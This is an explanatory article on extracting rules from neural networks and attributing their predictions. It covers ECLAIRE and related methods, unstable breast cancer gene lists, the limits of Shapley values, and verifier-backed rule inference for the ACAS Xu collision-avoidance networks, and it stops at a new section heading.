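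Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' method, ECLAIRE, substitutes whole conditions instead of single tests. For each hidden layer, it grows a tree that predicts the network's answer from that layer's activations. For each rule in that tree, it then grows a second tree that predicts, directly from the inputs, whether an example meets the rule's entire condition, such as "unit 4 is above 0.5 and unit 9 is at most 0.6". The paths that predict "true" become rules with the original rule's conclusion. ECLAIRE pools the rules from all the layers and combines their answers for each input by vote, with a default answer for inputs that meet none of them.

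Substitution now adds rules instead of multiplying them. If each of the three hidden layers supplies one rule, and each rule's condition is replaced by three rules in terms of the inputs, the final set contains nine rules. With C5.0, the running time grows at most in proportion to dN³m for a network with d hidden layers, N training examples and at most m activations in any layer. The running time of DeepRED and REM-D can grow exponentially.

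The hidden layers also help with XOR itself, as in a small network that Trieu and Son analysed. It has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and hidden layers of four and two units. In the second hidden layer, a single test on one unit separates the two answers. Rewriting that test directly in terms of the inputs would recreate the original problem, since neither input alone helps predict its result. But one unit in the first hidden layer has an activation of at most 0.223 only when both inputs are 0, and above 0.746 only when both are 1. A tree can easily find conditions like "both inputs are 0", because splitting on either input gives an information gain of 0.311.

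DeepRED and REM-D work back through the first layer to reach the inputs, while ECLAIRE examines that layer separately. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that decompositional methods do well on XOR because a network's internal representations act like extra training data. Judging from Trieu and Son's network, a more specific reason may be that an early layer can break XOR into parts that a tree can find.

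### Results on the XOR network

The results below are averages over the five runs. This version of DeepRED uses C5.0. The last row follows from the networks' accuracy.

| Rules | Fidelity | Number of rules (± standard deviation) | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5.0 trained on the network's outputs | 53% | 1 | 0 |
| DeepRED | 88.1% | 9,150 ± 16,010 | 4.8 |
| REM-D | 88.2% | 3,337 ± 6,281 | 4.5 |
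| ECLAIRE | 91.4% | 87 ± 16 | 3.0 |
| The four true rules | 96.6% | 4 | 2 |

ECLAIRE was also much faster, taking about 4 seconds compared with 116 for REM-D and 391 for DeepRED. Its rules rarely use any input except x1 and x2, whereas many of the other two methods' rules depend on irrelevant inputs. Counting how often each input appears in ECLAIRE's rules would show which two the network relies on.

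That person would still not have found the network's rule. ECLAIRE produced 87 rules where four would have done better, and nothing in the list shows that they approximate an XOR. Once somebody suspects an XOR, they can test for it by writing down the four rules and measuring their fidelity, which is easier than extracting the rule from the network.

The averages for DeepRED and REM-D are misleading. With only five runs, the standard deviation can exceed the mean by that much only if one run produced most of the rules. Shams and colleagues reported medians because their results varied so much between runs. On one breast cancer task, they found a median of 103 rules for REM-D, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported a mean of 1,573. ECLAIRE averaged 48 rules on that task, about 32 times fewer than REM-D's mean but only about half its median. ECLAIRE's rule sets varied much less in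 size, which is an advantage, but a typical REM-D rule set may be much smaller than the averages suggest.

All the scores are also somewhat inflated, because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried several values for the smallest group that a tree may split and reported the one that did best on the test data. On XOR, ECLAIRE could split groups as small as two, but DeepRED and REM-D did not finish in the time allowed with values below 25, so they had to use coarser trees.

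None of these fidelity scores proves a rule. Zilke describes an older method meant to prove rules, Sebastian Thrun's validity interval analysis, which Thrun applied to a network that computes XOR. The method starts from one example and widens the range of one randomly chosen input. It keeps the wider range if the analysis certifies that the network's answer stays the same throughout, and otherwise restores the old range. Converting a small ReLU network into an exactly equivalent tree also avoids relying on a sample.

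### Where looking inside the network stops helping

On real data, the pedagogical baseline was much stronger. The table gives each method's fidelity, with the average number of rules in brackets.

| Task | Hidden layers | C5.0 on the network's outputs | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METABRIC: hormone receptor status of breast tumours | 128, 16 | 93.0% (22) | 92.3% (1,573) | 94.7% (48) |
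| METABRIC: tissue type of breast tumours | 128, 16 | 89.3% (13) | 89.4% (71) | 89.4% (30) |
| MAGIC: gamma rays or background radiation | 64, 32, 16 | 85.4% (58) | 81.1% (3,617) | 87.4% (396) |
| MiniBooNE: electron neutrinos or background events | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 | 94.1% (151) | 87.3% (1,183) | 94.6% (1,485) |
| Recognising 26 printed letters | 128, 64 | 60.3% (468) | 4.0% (13,144) | 55.7% (1,219) |

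METABRIC is a dataset of 1,980 breast cancer patients. Both tasks use the activity of about a thousand genes. The first predicts whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, which helps doctors decide whether a patient might benefit from hormone therapy. ECLAIRE's gain of 1.7 percentage points on this task is worthwhile, since it requires only 26 extra rules.

The second task, telling ductal from lobular tumours, shows that a fidelity score can mean little when one class is rare. All the methods reached about 89% fidelity. But 91.3% of the tumours belong to the more common type, so always predicting that type would be more accurate than any rule set and about as accurate as the network. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues rightly prefer the AUC for this task, on which ECLAIRE scored 77.4%, the pedagogical baseline 72.5% and the network 88.4%. The rules therefore lost much of the network's ability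 to tell the two types apart.

On MiniBooNE, which has 130,065 examples, ECLAIRE's advantage shrank to half a percentage point. It needed 1,485 rules, almost ten times as many as the baseline, and took 49 minutes instead of a minute and a half. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that using only half the training data roughly halved both the extraction time and the number of rules, and lowered fidelity by no more than half a point. But a loss of that size could erase ECLAIRE's advantage on MiniBooNE, and it would still need about five times as many rules as the baseline.

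On letter recognition the order reversed, and the pedagogical baseline beat ECLAIRE by 4.6 points. DeepRED and REM-D were hardly better than guessing, which would be right about once in 26 tries. ECLAIRE probably did worse because of its second set of trees. With 26 classes, only a few examples meet any one intermediate condition, so each tree has to separate a few "true" cases from a great many "false" ones.

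Two further experiments on the letters suggest that the choice of tree-growing program mattered more than looking inside the network. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced C5.0 with CART, fidelity rose from 60.3% to 85.2% for the pedagogical baseline and from 55.7% to 85.3% for ECLAIRE, the decompositional method. These gains of about 25 and 30 points were much larger than the difference between the two methods, which was 4.6 points with C5.0 and 0.1 with CART. When ECLAIRE could also derive rules from the raw inputs, its fidelity rose to 64.7% with C5.0 and 88.8% with CART, but the CART version produced about 4,800 rules.

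The XOR result therefore doesn't generalise very far. Hidden layers help a great deal when the label depends on a combination of inputs that are useless on their own, but in most of the real tasks, single inputs evidently carry enough information for an ordinary tree to choose useful first splits.

### Can people use rule sets of this size?

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues say that rule sets with fewer than 50 rules are "easy to inspect and debug" for practitioners, but they didn't test this with any of them. The 48 rules for hormone receptor status contain about 137 conditions on gene activity, and ECLAIRE's rules for MiniBooNE contain about 8,600 conditions, compared with eight in the four true XOR rules.

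Voting makes the rules harder to use than these counts suggest. A tumour may meet three rules that predict "positive" and four that predict "negative", so a doctor who finds one matching rule still has to check the rest. A single line of an ECLAIRE rule set is therefore not a rule in the strict sense, because the other lines can outvote it. To establish a safety bound, such as that the rule set never predicts "negative" in some region, one would have to show that the "negative" rules cannot win the vote anywhere in that region. The bound would apply to the rule set, and the network might still behave differently.

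The content of the conditions also matters. One rule that Shams and colleagues extracted predicts a ductal tumour if the activity of the gene CDH1 is above 0.4 and that of OTUD6B is above 0.35. They acknowledge that such thresholds may not mean much biologically, and suggest looking for patterns across many rules instead. A long list may be useful for that purpose even if nobody reads every rule.

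Research on users provides only indirect evidence. Zilke cites Huysmans and colleagues (2011) and Freitas (2014) as showing that some forms of rules are easier to interpret than plain if-then statements, and notes that Freitas objects to measuring comprehensibility by size alone. Shams and colleagues cite user studies in which another kind of explanation, scores for the importance of each input, did not necessarily improve people's understanding of a model, so it isn't safe to assume that an explanation helps because it looks simple.

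Neither line of research shows how people would cope with 48 rules, let alone 1,485. Researchers could test this directly by having people predict the network's answers to new cases, some with the rules and some without.

### Methods from 2026

Three recent methods try to avoid the long lists, each in a different way.

Trieu and Son's system, xDNN(ASP), grows trees from the output back to the inputs, much as DeepRED does, but keeps each layer's rules separate in a logic program instead of merging them. A computer then works through the chain of rules for any given input. Because the rules are not merged, they don't multiply, and the program grows only in proportion to the network. But the intermediate rules contain conditions such as "unit 1 in layer 1 is at most 0.223", which a reader can't interpret without further analysis. Trieu and Son acknowledge that the programs may be hard to inspect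 by eye, and recommend them for tasks like finding the important inputs.

In Trieu and Son's main XOR test, the networks had one hidden layer of up to 128 units. The best network was 96.3% accurate and its extracted program was 94% accurate, while ECLAIRE had reached 91.8% on its three-layer network. Trieu and Son measure fidelity by comparing these accuracies rather than by checking whether the program and the network agree on each point. With two possible labels and accuracies of 96.3% and 94%, the network and program could agree on anywhere from 90.3% to 97.7% of points, so the program may or may not be more faithful than ECLAIRE's rules.

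They also ran ECLAIRE on one of their own networks, and its accuracy ranged from about 65% to 99.5% across the five runs. That casts some doubt on ECLAIRE's reputation for stability, although the network had only one hidden layer, so ECLAIRE had only one set of activations to work with.

Trieu and Son then made the task harder by taking the XOR of three inputs, which requires eight rules. Even two of the inputs together give no information about the output, so a tree has to make two splits with no information gain before a third becomes useful. The Weka tree's accuracy fell to 52.3%. The extracted programs were 8 to 10 points less accurate than their networks, compared with 1 to 3 points on the two-input task. Extraction became less reliable as the rule became more complicated, even though the networks still solved the task more than 90% of the time. The analysis did show that only a few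 hidden units mattered much, and a new network trained with 10 hidden units instead of 128 was just as accurate.

NeuroRule, the evolutionary method of Kodavanti and colleagues, does not change how the network is trained. Their tests used networks with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units to classify patients in three medical datasets. The reward for brevity that shortened the breast cancer rules also cut the average rule set from 103 conditions to 6 on one version of the diabetes data, and from 132 to 7 on the matching heart disease data. These rule sets are short enough for a person to read, and their accuracy is almost unchanged.

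It is less clear whether the rules describe the networks, because the tables report accuracy but not fidelity, which is how often the rules and the network agree. On the diabetes data, the network was right for 74.9% of patients and the short rules for 72.4%. With those accuracies, the two could agree on anywhere from 47.3% to 97.5% of patients. The true figure is probably towards the upper end, because the evolutionary search rewards agreement.

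*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* changes the training to push the weights to −1, 0 or 1, because a unit with such weights and a suitable bias computes a logical "and" or "or" exactly, in a logic that allows degrees of truth. The whole network can be read as a formula only if every unit ends up in this form.

In tests on six small datasets, with between 17 and 111 inputs, this happened fully only once, on MONK-3, an artificial problem about imaginary robots. The network had a single block, one unit wide. Under the network's formula, a robot belongs to the class if it has neither a certain body shape nor a certain jacket colour. The formula was right 97.2% of the time, but the average accuracy over ten attempts on that dataset was only 71.4%. The paper also presents a five-variable formula for heart disease with 85% accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with its results table, where all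 ten attempts with the same training method scored 60%.

Even with more reliable training, this approach would not explain a network already in use. Someone would have to replace that network with a new one and show that the new one performs well enough.

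## Breast cancer genes: feature selection and unstable lists

The rules ECLAIRE extracted for breast tumours contained well over a hundred conditions on gene activity. Feature selection can shorten such rules by first reducing the number of inputs. In 2002, Laura van 't Veer and colleagues used it to find 70 genes whose activity predicted whether a breast tumour would spread within five years. A reliable forecast could spare low-risk patients chemotherapy. The team started with about 25,000 genes, kept the 5,000 whose activity varied most clearly, and ranked them by correlation with the outcome in 78 patients.

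Other groups were also publishing lists, and the lists hardly overlapped. One list of 456 genes and another of 231 shared only 17. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, asked whether different patients, equipment and statistics could explain the mismatch, or whether a single dataset would also produce conflicting lists.

### Filters, wrappers and embedded methods

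A filter scores the features before anyone trains a model. Van 't Veer's ranking by correlation was a filter. Another common score is the mutual information I(X; Y) between a feature X and the outcome Y, which is the information gain from splitting the patients by their value of X.

Relief, which Kenji Kira and Larry Rendell published in 1992, compares similar patients instead. It scales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and picks a patient x at random. It then finds the most similar patient with the same outcome (the "hit") and the most similar one with the other outcome (the "miss"), and updates the weight of each feature i:

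wᵢ ← wᵢ − (xᵢ − hitᵢ)² + (xᵢ − missᵢ)²

If a gene's activity is 0.8 in the patient, 0.7 in the hit and 0.3 in the miss, its weight rises by 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. After many patients, the program keeps the features with the highest average weights. Relief can detect features that matter only in combination, such as the two XOR inputs, which individually have no mutual information with the label. But it doesn't detect when two features carry the same information.

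The mRMR method ("minimum redundancy, maximum relevance") deals with that problem. It builds up a set S one feature at a time, each time adding the feature f with the highest value of

J(f) = I(f; Y) − (1/|S|) Σₛ I(f; s)

where s runs over the features already in S. Consider three genes in eight invented patients:

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer spread | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
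| Gene A | high | high | high | low | low | low | low | high |
| Gene B | high | high | high | low | low | low | low | high |
| Gene C | high | high | low | high | high | high | low | low |

Genes A and B each carry 0.189 bits of information about the outcome, and C carries only 0.049. A plain ranking would choose A and B. If mRMR starts with A, which ties with B, then B scores 0.189 − 1 = −0.811 because it repeats A exactly, and C scores 0.049 − 0.049 = 0. mRMR therefore adds C, which is the better choice because A and C together carry 0.406 bits, while A and B together carry 0.189. But the choice of A over B was arbitrary, and one different measurement could have reversed it.

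A wrapper trains a model on each candidate subset of features and compares the models' errors on held-out data. Forward selection starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that lowers the error most. Backward selection starts with all of them and repeatedly removes the one whose removal gives the lowest error. Wrappers account for how features work together in a particular kind of model, but they take a lot of computation. Choosing 70 genes from 5,852 by forward selection would mean training 407,225 models. With so many candidates and so few patients, some subsets would also do well by luck.

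Embedded methods select features during training. The best-known is the lasso, which fits a linear model by minimising

½ Σₖ (yₖ − Σⱼ βⱼxₖⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

Here yₖ is the outcome of patient k, xₖⱼ is the value of feature j for that patient, and βⱼ is the feature's coefficient. The second term penalizes large coefficients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the features are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, the penalty moves every coefficient towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.2, a coefficient of 0.5 becomes 0.3 and one of 0.1 becomes 0, which removes that feature. For identical genes like A and B, the fit and the penalty stay the same however the model splits a positive coefficient between them, so the lasso also gives no basis for choosing one over the other.

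### Many lists from one dataset

Ein-Dor and colleagues reanalysed van 't Veer's data, using 96 patients and 5,852 genes. They found 1,234 genes that correlated with the outcome, and expected about 10% of these to be false positives. They then ranked all the genes using 77 of the patients, as van 't Veer had done, and built predictors from successive groups of 70. Seven other groups, including the genes ranked 701 to 770, predicted the outcome as well as the top 70 did.

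To check that this result did not depend on one split, they randomly divided the patients 1,000 times into 77 for training and 19 for testing. In more than 70% of the splits, at least one lower-ranked group made no more errors than the top 70 genes in both training and testing. This is good evidence that genes outside the top 70 also carry predictive information, but weaker evidence that the groups were equally good. With 19 test patients, one extra error changes the error rate by about five percentage points, and when many groups are compared with the top 70, some will match it by chance.

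The ranking was also unstable. Two top-70 lists based on different sets of 77 of the 96 patients had 33.7 genes in common on average. Any two such sets share at least 58 patients, so the lists overlap more than lists from separate studies would. Drawing patients with replacement, to imitate independent studies, reduced the overlap to 12.2 genes.

The lists are unstable because of statistical noise. With 77 patients, a gene's measured correlation with the outcome varies by about 0.1 from sample to sample. The leading genes have correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, and hundreds of others have correlations nearly as high, so this variation is enough to reorder the list. Some genes with known roles in cancer ranked below the top 70, such as EZH2 at 92 and NRAS at 260. Ein-Dor and colleagues concluded that a prognostic list can be useful without identifying the genes that drive the disease, and that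 researchers looking for drug targets should search the much longer list of genes related to survival.

### How many patients a stable list needs

In *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list* (2006), Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany calculated how quickly the lists would become stable as the number of patients grew. Their model treats each measured correlation, after a standard transformation, as the true value plus random noise with variance 1/(n − 3), where n is the number of patients. With 77 patients, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.12. In one breast cancer dataset, they estimated that the true correlations had a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so the noise was larger than the differences the ranking was meant to detect. With 2,500 patients, the standard deviation of the noise falls to 0.02. The model implied that two lists would share 20% of their genes with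 roughly 500 to 800 patients, and half of them with 2,000 to 3,000.

In *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, Kim (2009) tested the lower end of this forecast on 1,372 tumour samples from eight studies. Kim repeatedly drew patients at random, listed the 100 genes most strongly associated with survival, and compared the lists. The average overlap was 1.33% with 100 patients and 16.56% with 600, which Kim considers good agreement with the model. But two random draws of 600 from 1,372 patients share about 262 patients, so independent studies of that size would probably agree less.

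The figure of 2,000 to 3,000 patients is an extrapolation, and Jacobovic (2017) argues in *Are Thousands of Samples Really Needed to Generate Robust Gene-List for Prediction* that it may be too high. The model assumes that the noise in different genes' correlations is independent, and Jacobovic proves that this can fail when the data are normally distributed. Jacobovic also simulated a disease that depends on only a few genes. The measured correlations still passed the visual check that Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany had used to test their assumptions, but the model overestimated the number of patients required. This is a fair criticism of the check, but it doesn't show that breast cancer resembles the simulation, in which all the genes were independent of one another. Kim's results also give no sign that a few hundred patients are enough.

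Predictors built from unstable gene lists can still make similar predictions. Fan, Oh and colleagues (2006), in *Concordance among Gene-Expression–Based Predictors for Breast Cancer*, applied five predictors to the same 295 tumours and found that most of them agreed about the outcome despite having few genes in common. According to *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer*, the 70-gene list and another well-known list have only two genes in common, but they share 142 groups of genes with related functions. The different genes on these lists may reflect the same biological processes.

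However, predictors that agree can still be wrong. Kim's simplest predictors, trained on 200 patients, agreed on 91% of cases but were wrong on 39%, while guessing would have been wrong on 50%. If both figures held for the same patients, two predictors would both be wrong on about 34% of them. The genes also may not have added much to what doctors already knew. *Predictive gene lists for breast cancer prognosis* cites work in which the 70 genes predicted no better than a standard clinical index or a neural network that used only traditional measurements.

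### What a trained network uses

All of these lists describe the data, or a model trained to make the list. To study a network already in use, one has to keep it fixed and change its inputs. For all eight invented patients, a network that predicts "spread" whenever gene A is high would give the same answers as one that predicts it whenever gene B is high, so no analysis of the data could show which rule a network had learned.

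Permutation importance can. A program shuffles one input among the patients, runs the network again, and records how much accuracy it loses:

importance(j) = accuracy on the original data − accuracy with input j shuffled

The network that uses gene A is right for six of the eight patients. Shuffling A reduces its average accuracy to 50%, so A has an importance of 25 percentage points. B has an importance of 0. For the other network, the two importances are reversed.

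This test can miss genes that the network uses when inputs are correlated. Suppose a fourth gene, D, also matches A in every patient, and a network predicts "spread" when at least two of A, B and D are high. Shuffling A never changes the prediction, because B and D still match each other and two matching genes are enough to determine it. The same is true of shuffling B or D, so all three genes have an importance of zero, even though the network uses nothing else. Shuffling the three together would reveal the dependence, but someone would first have to suspect that they belong together. Shuffling also creates combinations of values that never occur in real patients, and the network's errors on them count towards the score.

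Shapley values, which come from game theory, explain a single prediction by dividing it among the inputs. The calculation starts with the network's average output, then fixes the inputs at the patient's values one by one. Each input receives the average change it causes over all possible orders:

φⱼ = Σₛ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, p is the number of inputs and S runs over every set of inputs that does not contain j. The term v(S) is the network's average output when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the rest vary. With 70 genes there are about 10²¹ sets, so programs such as SHAP, the most popular one, estimate the values from a sample of these sets.

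For a patient in whom A, B and D are all high, the vote-counting network outputs 1 ("spread"), while its average output is ½. Fixing the first gene at the patient's value leaves the average unchanged if the other two vary together. Fixing the second raises it to 1, and fixing the third has no further effect. Each gene comes second in a third of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is ⅓ × ½ = ⅙. Here Shapley values reveal a dependence that permutation importance misses.

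They have their own problem with correlation, though, which depends on how the other inputs vary. One method draws only values that are plausible given the fixed ones. For the network that uses only gene A, fixing B at "high" then implies that A is high too, so B receives ¼, the same as A, although the network doesn't use B. The other method draws the remaining inputs regardless of the fixed ones. It correctly assigns zero to B, but it relies on the network's output for patients with high B and low A, and there are no such patients in the data.

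### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that it isn't safe to infer from these scores how changing an input would change the output. People often do this, taking a positive score to mean that raising the input would raise the output, and a score near zero to mean that changing the input would make no difference. One clinical trial study concluded from scores near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

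Their theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the network's output for this input minus its average output over a baseline set of inputs. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's slopes along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

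Suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of behaviour near a given input apart, for example "the output rises with gene A" and "the output falls with gene A". The user applies some test to the scores. Let its sensitivity be the chance that it detects the second behaviour when present, and its specificity the chance that it doesn't raise a false alarm, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

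specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so no test based only on these scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

A model with one input shows how this happens. Suppose a gene's activity is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the baseline patients, and one patient's is 0.8. The model's score follows one straight line for activity from 0 to 0.6 and another from 0.6 to 1. Because there is only one input, completeness means its attribution must equal the patient's score minus the average score.

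| Score at 0, 0.6 and 1 | Patient's score | Average score | Attribution | Effect of raising the gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.6, 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Score rises |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | No change |
| 0, 1.4, 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Score falls |

The attribution is 0.3 in every row because it depends on the model's outputs for patients far from this one. The general proof likewise keeps the model's behaviour fixed near the input and changes it elsewhere to give the attribution any chosen value.

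Two assumptions make this possible. First, the input has to vary continuously around the value in question, and some of the baseline has to lie outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. Second, the class of possible models has to include ones that behave as specified near the input and consist of a few linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. If the user knew the model was linear, the theorem would not apply, and most attribution methods would describe the model correctly.

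The theorem concerns the worst case, so ordinary training might still produce networks whose attributions are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They changed individual inputs by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that measure only the network's local slope sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images. The experiments used small networks and 20 examples per dataset, so they show that the problem occurs in practice but not how common it is.

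*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to individual inputs fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that attribution to whole groups can succeed, much as shuffling A, B and D together does. The paper unfairly criticizes Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward, since they do propose one.

Their proposal is to change the inputs many times and look at the outputs, as in the test that switches the asthma input. If the user knows a limit L on how steeply the output can change, n random queries within a distance δ of the input will detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

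1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and will never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance of detecting the effect of one input. For ten inputs that may act together, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a chance of over 90% takes about 20,000 queries. The number grows exponentially, and at the same rate 70 genes would need about 10²⁸.

### From a list of inputs to a safety bound

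Suppose a hospital wants to establish that a network never predicts a good outcome when gene A's activity is above some threshold. A list of selected features can point to gene A, but it doesn't contain the threshold. Mutual information and permutation importance have no direction, so they don't show whether high or low activity leads to a bad prediction. Lasso coefficients have a direction, but it describes the lasso's own linear model rather than the network. A Shapley value can be positive even where raising the gene's activity lowers the network's score, as in the last row of the table above.

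The network may use a gene that is missing from the list. Each of the three voting genes had a permutation importance of zero, but changing two of them at once would change the prediction. Lists selected from the data are even less reliable for identifying the genes a network uses, since another sample of 77 patients would have replaced about 58 of the 70 genes.

A list can still save work by showing which inputs to vary first in a search for counterexamples. Any counterexample the search finds disproves the bound, even if the list was unreliable. If the search finds none, a verifier has to prove the bound with every input free to vary over its permitted range, including the thousands of genes not on the list.

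## Aircraft collision avoidance: rules inferred from neuron activations

Proving a bound is much easier when a network has few inputs. Researchers have built a version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, out of small neural networks with five inputs each. In *UR4NNV*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024) call these networks a widely used benchmark for verifiers, but say an exact proof can take hours or days even for a small network. The networks also suit rule extraction because people can usually tell whether a rule makes sense from the geometry of an encounter between two aircraft, a check that a list of genes doesn't allow.

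### The networks and their advisories

ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level*, other members of the family serve airliners and helicopters. ACAS Xu uses seven pieces of information about a drone and a nearby aircraft, the intruder:

- the distance between them, in feet
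- θ, the direction of the intruder as seen from the drone, in radians (0 is straight ahead and positive angles are to the left)
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed, in feet per second
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height
- the previous advisory

The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn is necessary), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The previous advisory and the time until loss of vertical separation determine which of 45 networks to use, and that network receives the other five values. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and gives each advisory a score, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

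### An earlier proposal from flight control

The idea of using extracted rules to check aviation software predates these networks. Taylor and Darrah (2005) argued in *Rule extraction as a formal method for the verification and validation of neural networks* that rule extraction fits the definition of a formal method (the use of logic to specify and check software), although nobody had classified it as one.

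*Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks* (Darrah, Taylor and Skias, 2004) extracts rules from a flight-control network that NASA had flown on a modified F-15 fighter. The network learns during flight so that the controller can adapt if, for example, a control surface fails. It stores a set of reference points and assigns each input to the nearest one. For each point, Darrah and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest value of every variable among the training inputs assigned to it. One of the resulting rules applies when the Mach number is between 0.739 and 0.774, the altitude is between 20,271 and 21,234, and two angles lie in narrow ranges. It then gives a range for each of four numbers that describe how the aircraft responds.

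They compared such ranges with the project's requirements documents. A rule that extended beyond the permitted speeds or altitudes would show where more simulation was needed. This use is practical, but the evidence that the rules matched the network was weak. The rules and the network agreed on 82% of test cases from a standard dataset of iris flowers, and Darrah and colleagues were still looking for a way to measure accuracy on the flight data. If a network keeps learning, the rules also describe it only as it was when they were extracted.

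### Rules made of units that are on or off

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, combined rule extraction with a verifier. They start from the observation that much of a ReLU network's logic lies in which units are on (positive output) and which are off (zero output). Their main method has five steps:

1. Run the network on many inputs. For one layer, record which units are on and which are off, along with the network's answer.
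2. Grow a decision tree that predicts the answer from these records. Each path is a pattern, such as "unit 3 on, unit 8 off".
3. Keep only the pure paths, on which all the recorded inputs have the same answer, and sort them by support.
4. Ask a verifier to prove that every possible input with this pattern gets that answer. They used one called Reluplex.
5. If the verifier finds a counterexample, strengthen the pattern by adding every unit in the layer that has the same status for all the supporting inputs. If that fails too, fix every unit in the layer to its status for one supporting input. If even that fails, discard the pattern.

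The paper illustrates this with a network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

g₁ = ReLU(0.5h₁ − 0.2h₂)  g₂ = ReLU(−0.5h₁ + 0.1h₂)

y₁ = g₁ − g₂  y₂ = g₂ − g₁

The network chooses class 1 if y₁ is greater than y₂. Five recorded inputs give this table:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
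| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |

The program keeps the pattern "h₁ on, h₂ off" because it leads to class 1 both times it occurs. It discards "both on" because the two inputs with that pattern get different classes.

In this pattern, h₁ is on, so x₁ − x₂ > 0, and h₂ is off, so x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. With h₂ at zero, g₁ equals 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is positive, and g₂ is zero because its sum is negative. So y₁ is positive, y₂ is negative, and the network chooses class 1. The rule suggested by the two examples therefore holds for every input that meets these two conditions, which together cover a quarter of the plane.

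This works because a ReLU unit outputs its sum unchanged when it is on and zero when it is off. Once a pattern fixes the on/off state of every unit that feeds into the ones it mentions, the network up to that point is a linear function, and each unit in the pattern adds one linear inequality on the inputs. Gopinath and colleagues call the resulting rule an input property. They call a pattern that mentions only units in a later layer a layer property.

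Layer properties tend to cover more inputs. In the example, the input (1, 0) gets class 1 but doesn't meet the rule about h₁ and h₂. The pattern "g₁ on, g₂ off" in the second hidden layer covers every input that gets class 1, including this one. However, that pattern corresponds to two sets of inequalities, one for h₂ off and one for h₂ on. Larger networks can have far more sets, since two earlier layers of 50 units each allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ on/off combinations. A reader may therefore learn little about the inputs from a layer property, even if it is easy to write down.

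The paper also describes a method that starts from a single input. It records the status of every unit in the network, then removes these conditions one layer at a time, starting with the last, while a verifier checks that the remaining conditions still guarantee the answer. If it can't remove a whole layer, it tries removing that layer's conditions one by one. Starting from (1, −1), this produces the same rule about h₁ and h₂. On a network that reads handwritten digits, the rules varied greatly. One rule for the digit 6 fixed 11 units and covered 3,904 training images, while one for the digit 9 fixed all 100 hidden units and covered a single image.

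### What the verifier proved about ACAS Xu

Gopinath and colleagues analysed one of the 45 networks, using 384,221 inputs. Growing the trees took about 45 seconds per layer. The paper's table lists 25 groups of patterns, one for each combination of five layers and five advisories, with about 45,000 patterns in total, although the text gives the number of layer patterns as 25.

These patterns describe "clear of conflict" much better than turns. The largest pattern, in layer 5, predicts "clear of conflict" and covers 109,417 inputs, or 28% of them. No pattern for any of the four turns covers more than 2,138 inputs. In layer 5, the program needed 776 patterns to cover 3,742 "weak left" inputs, fewer than five inputs per pattern. The method therefore compresses the network's behaviour poorly in the encounters where a wrong advisory could cause a collision.

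The verifier did not prove the largest pattern as the tree had produced it, but after two rounds of strengthening, the proof finished within five minutes. In a later proof that used the same pattern, the strengthened version fixed 48 of the layer's 50 units. The support of 109,417 is for the original pattern. The paper does not report the support for the strengthened one, which may cover far fewer inputs.

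They also broke the layer pattern down into input properties and proved 3,600 of them, at an average of one minute each. These properties came from only 5,532 recorded inputs, or 1.4% of the dataset, so each accounts for about 1.5 recorded inputs on average. Each property also covers unrecorded inputs in its region, but describing the whole network this way would take many more properties.

### Boxes that experts could read

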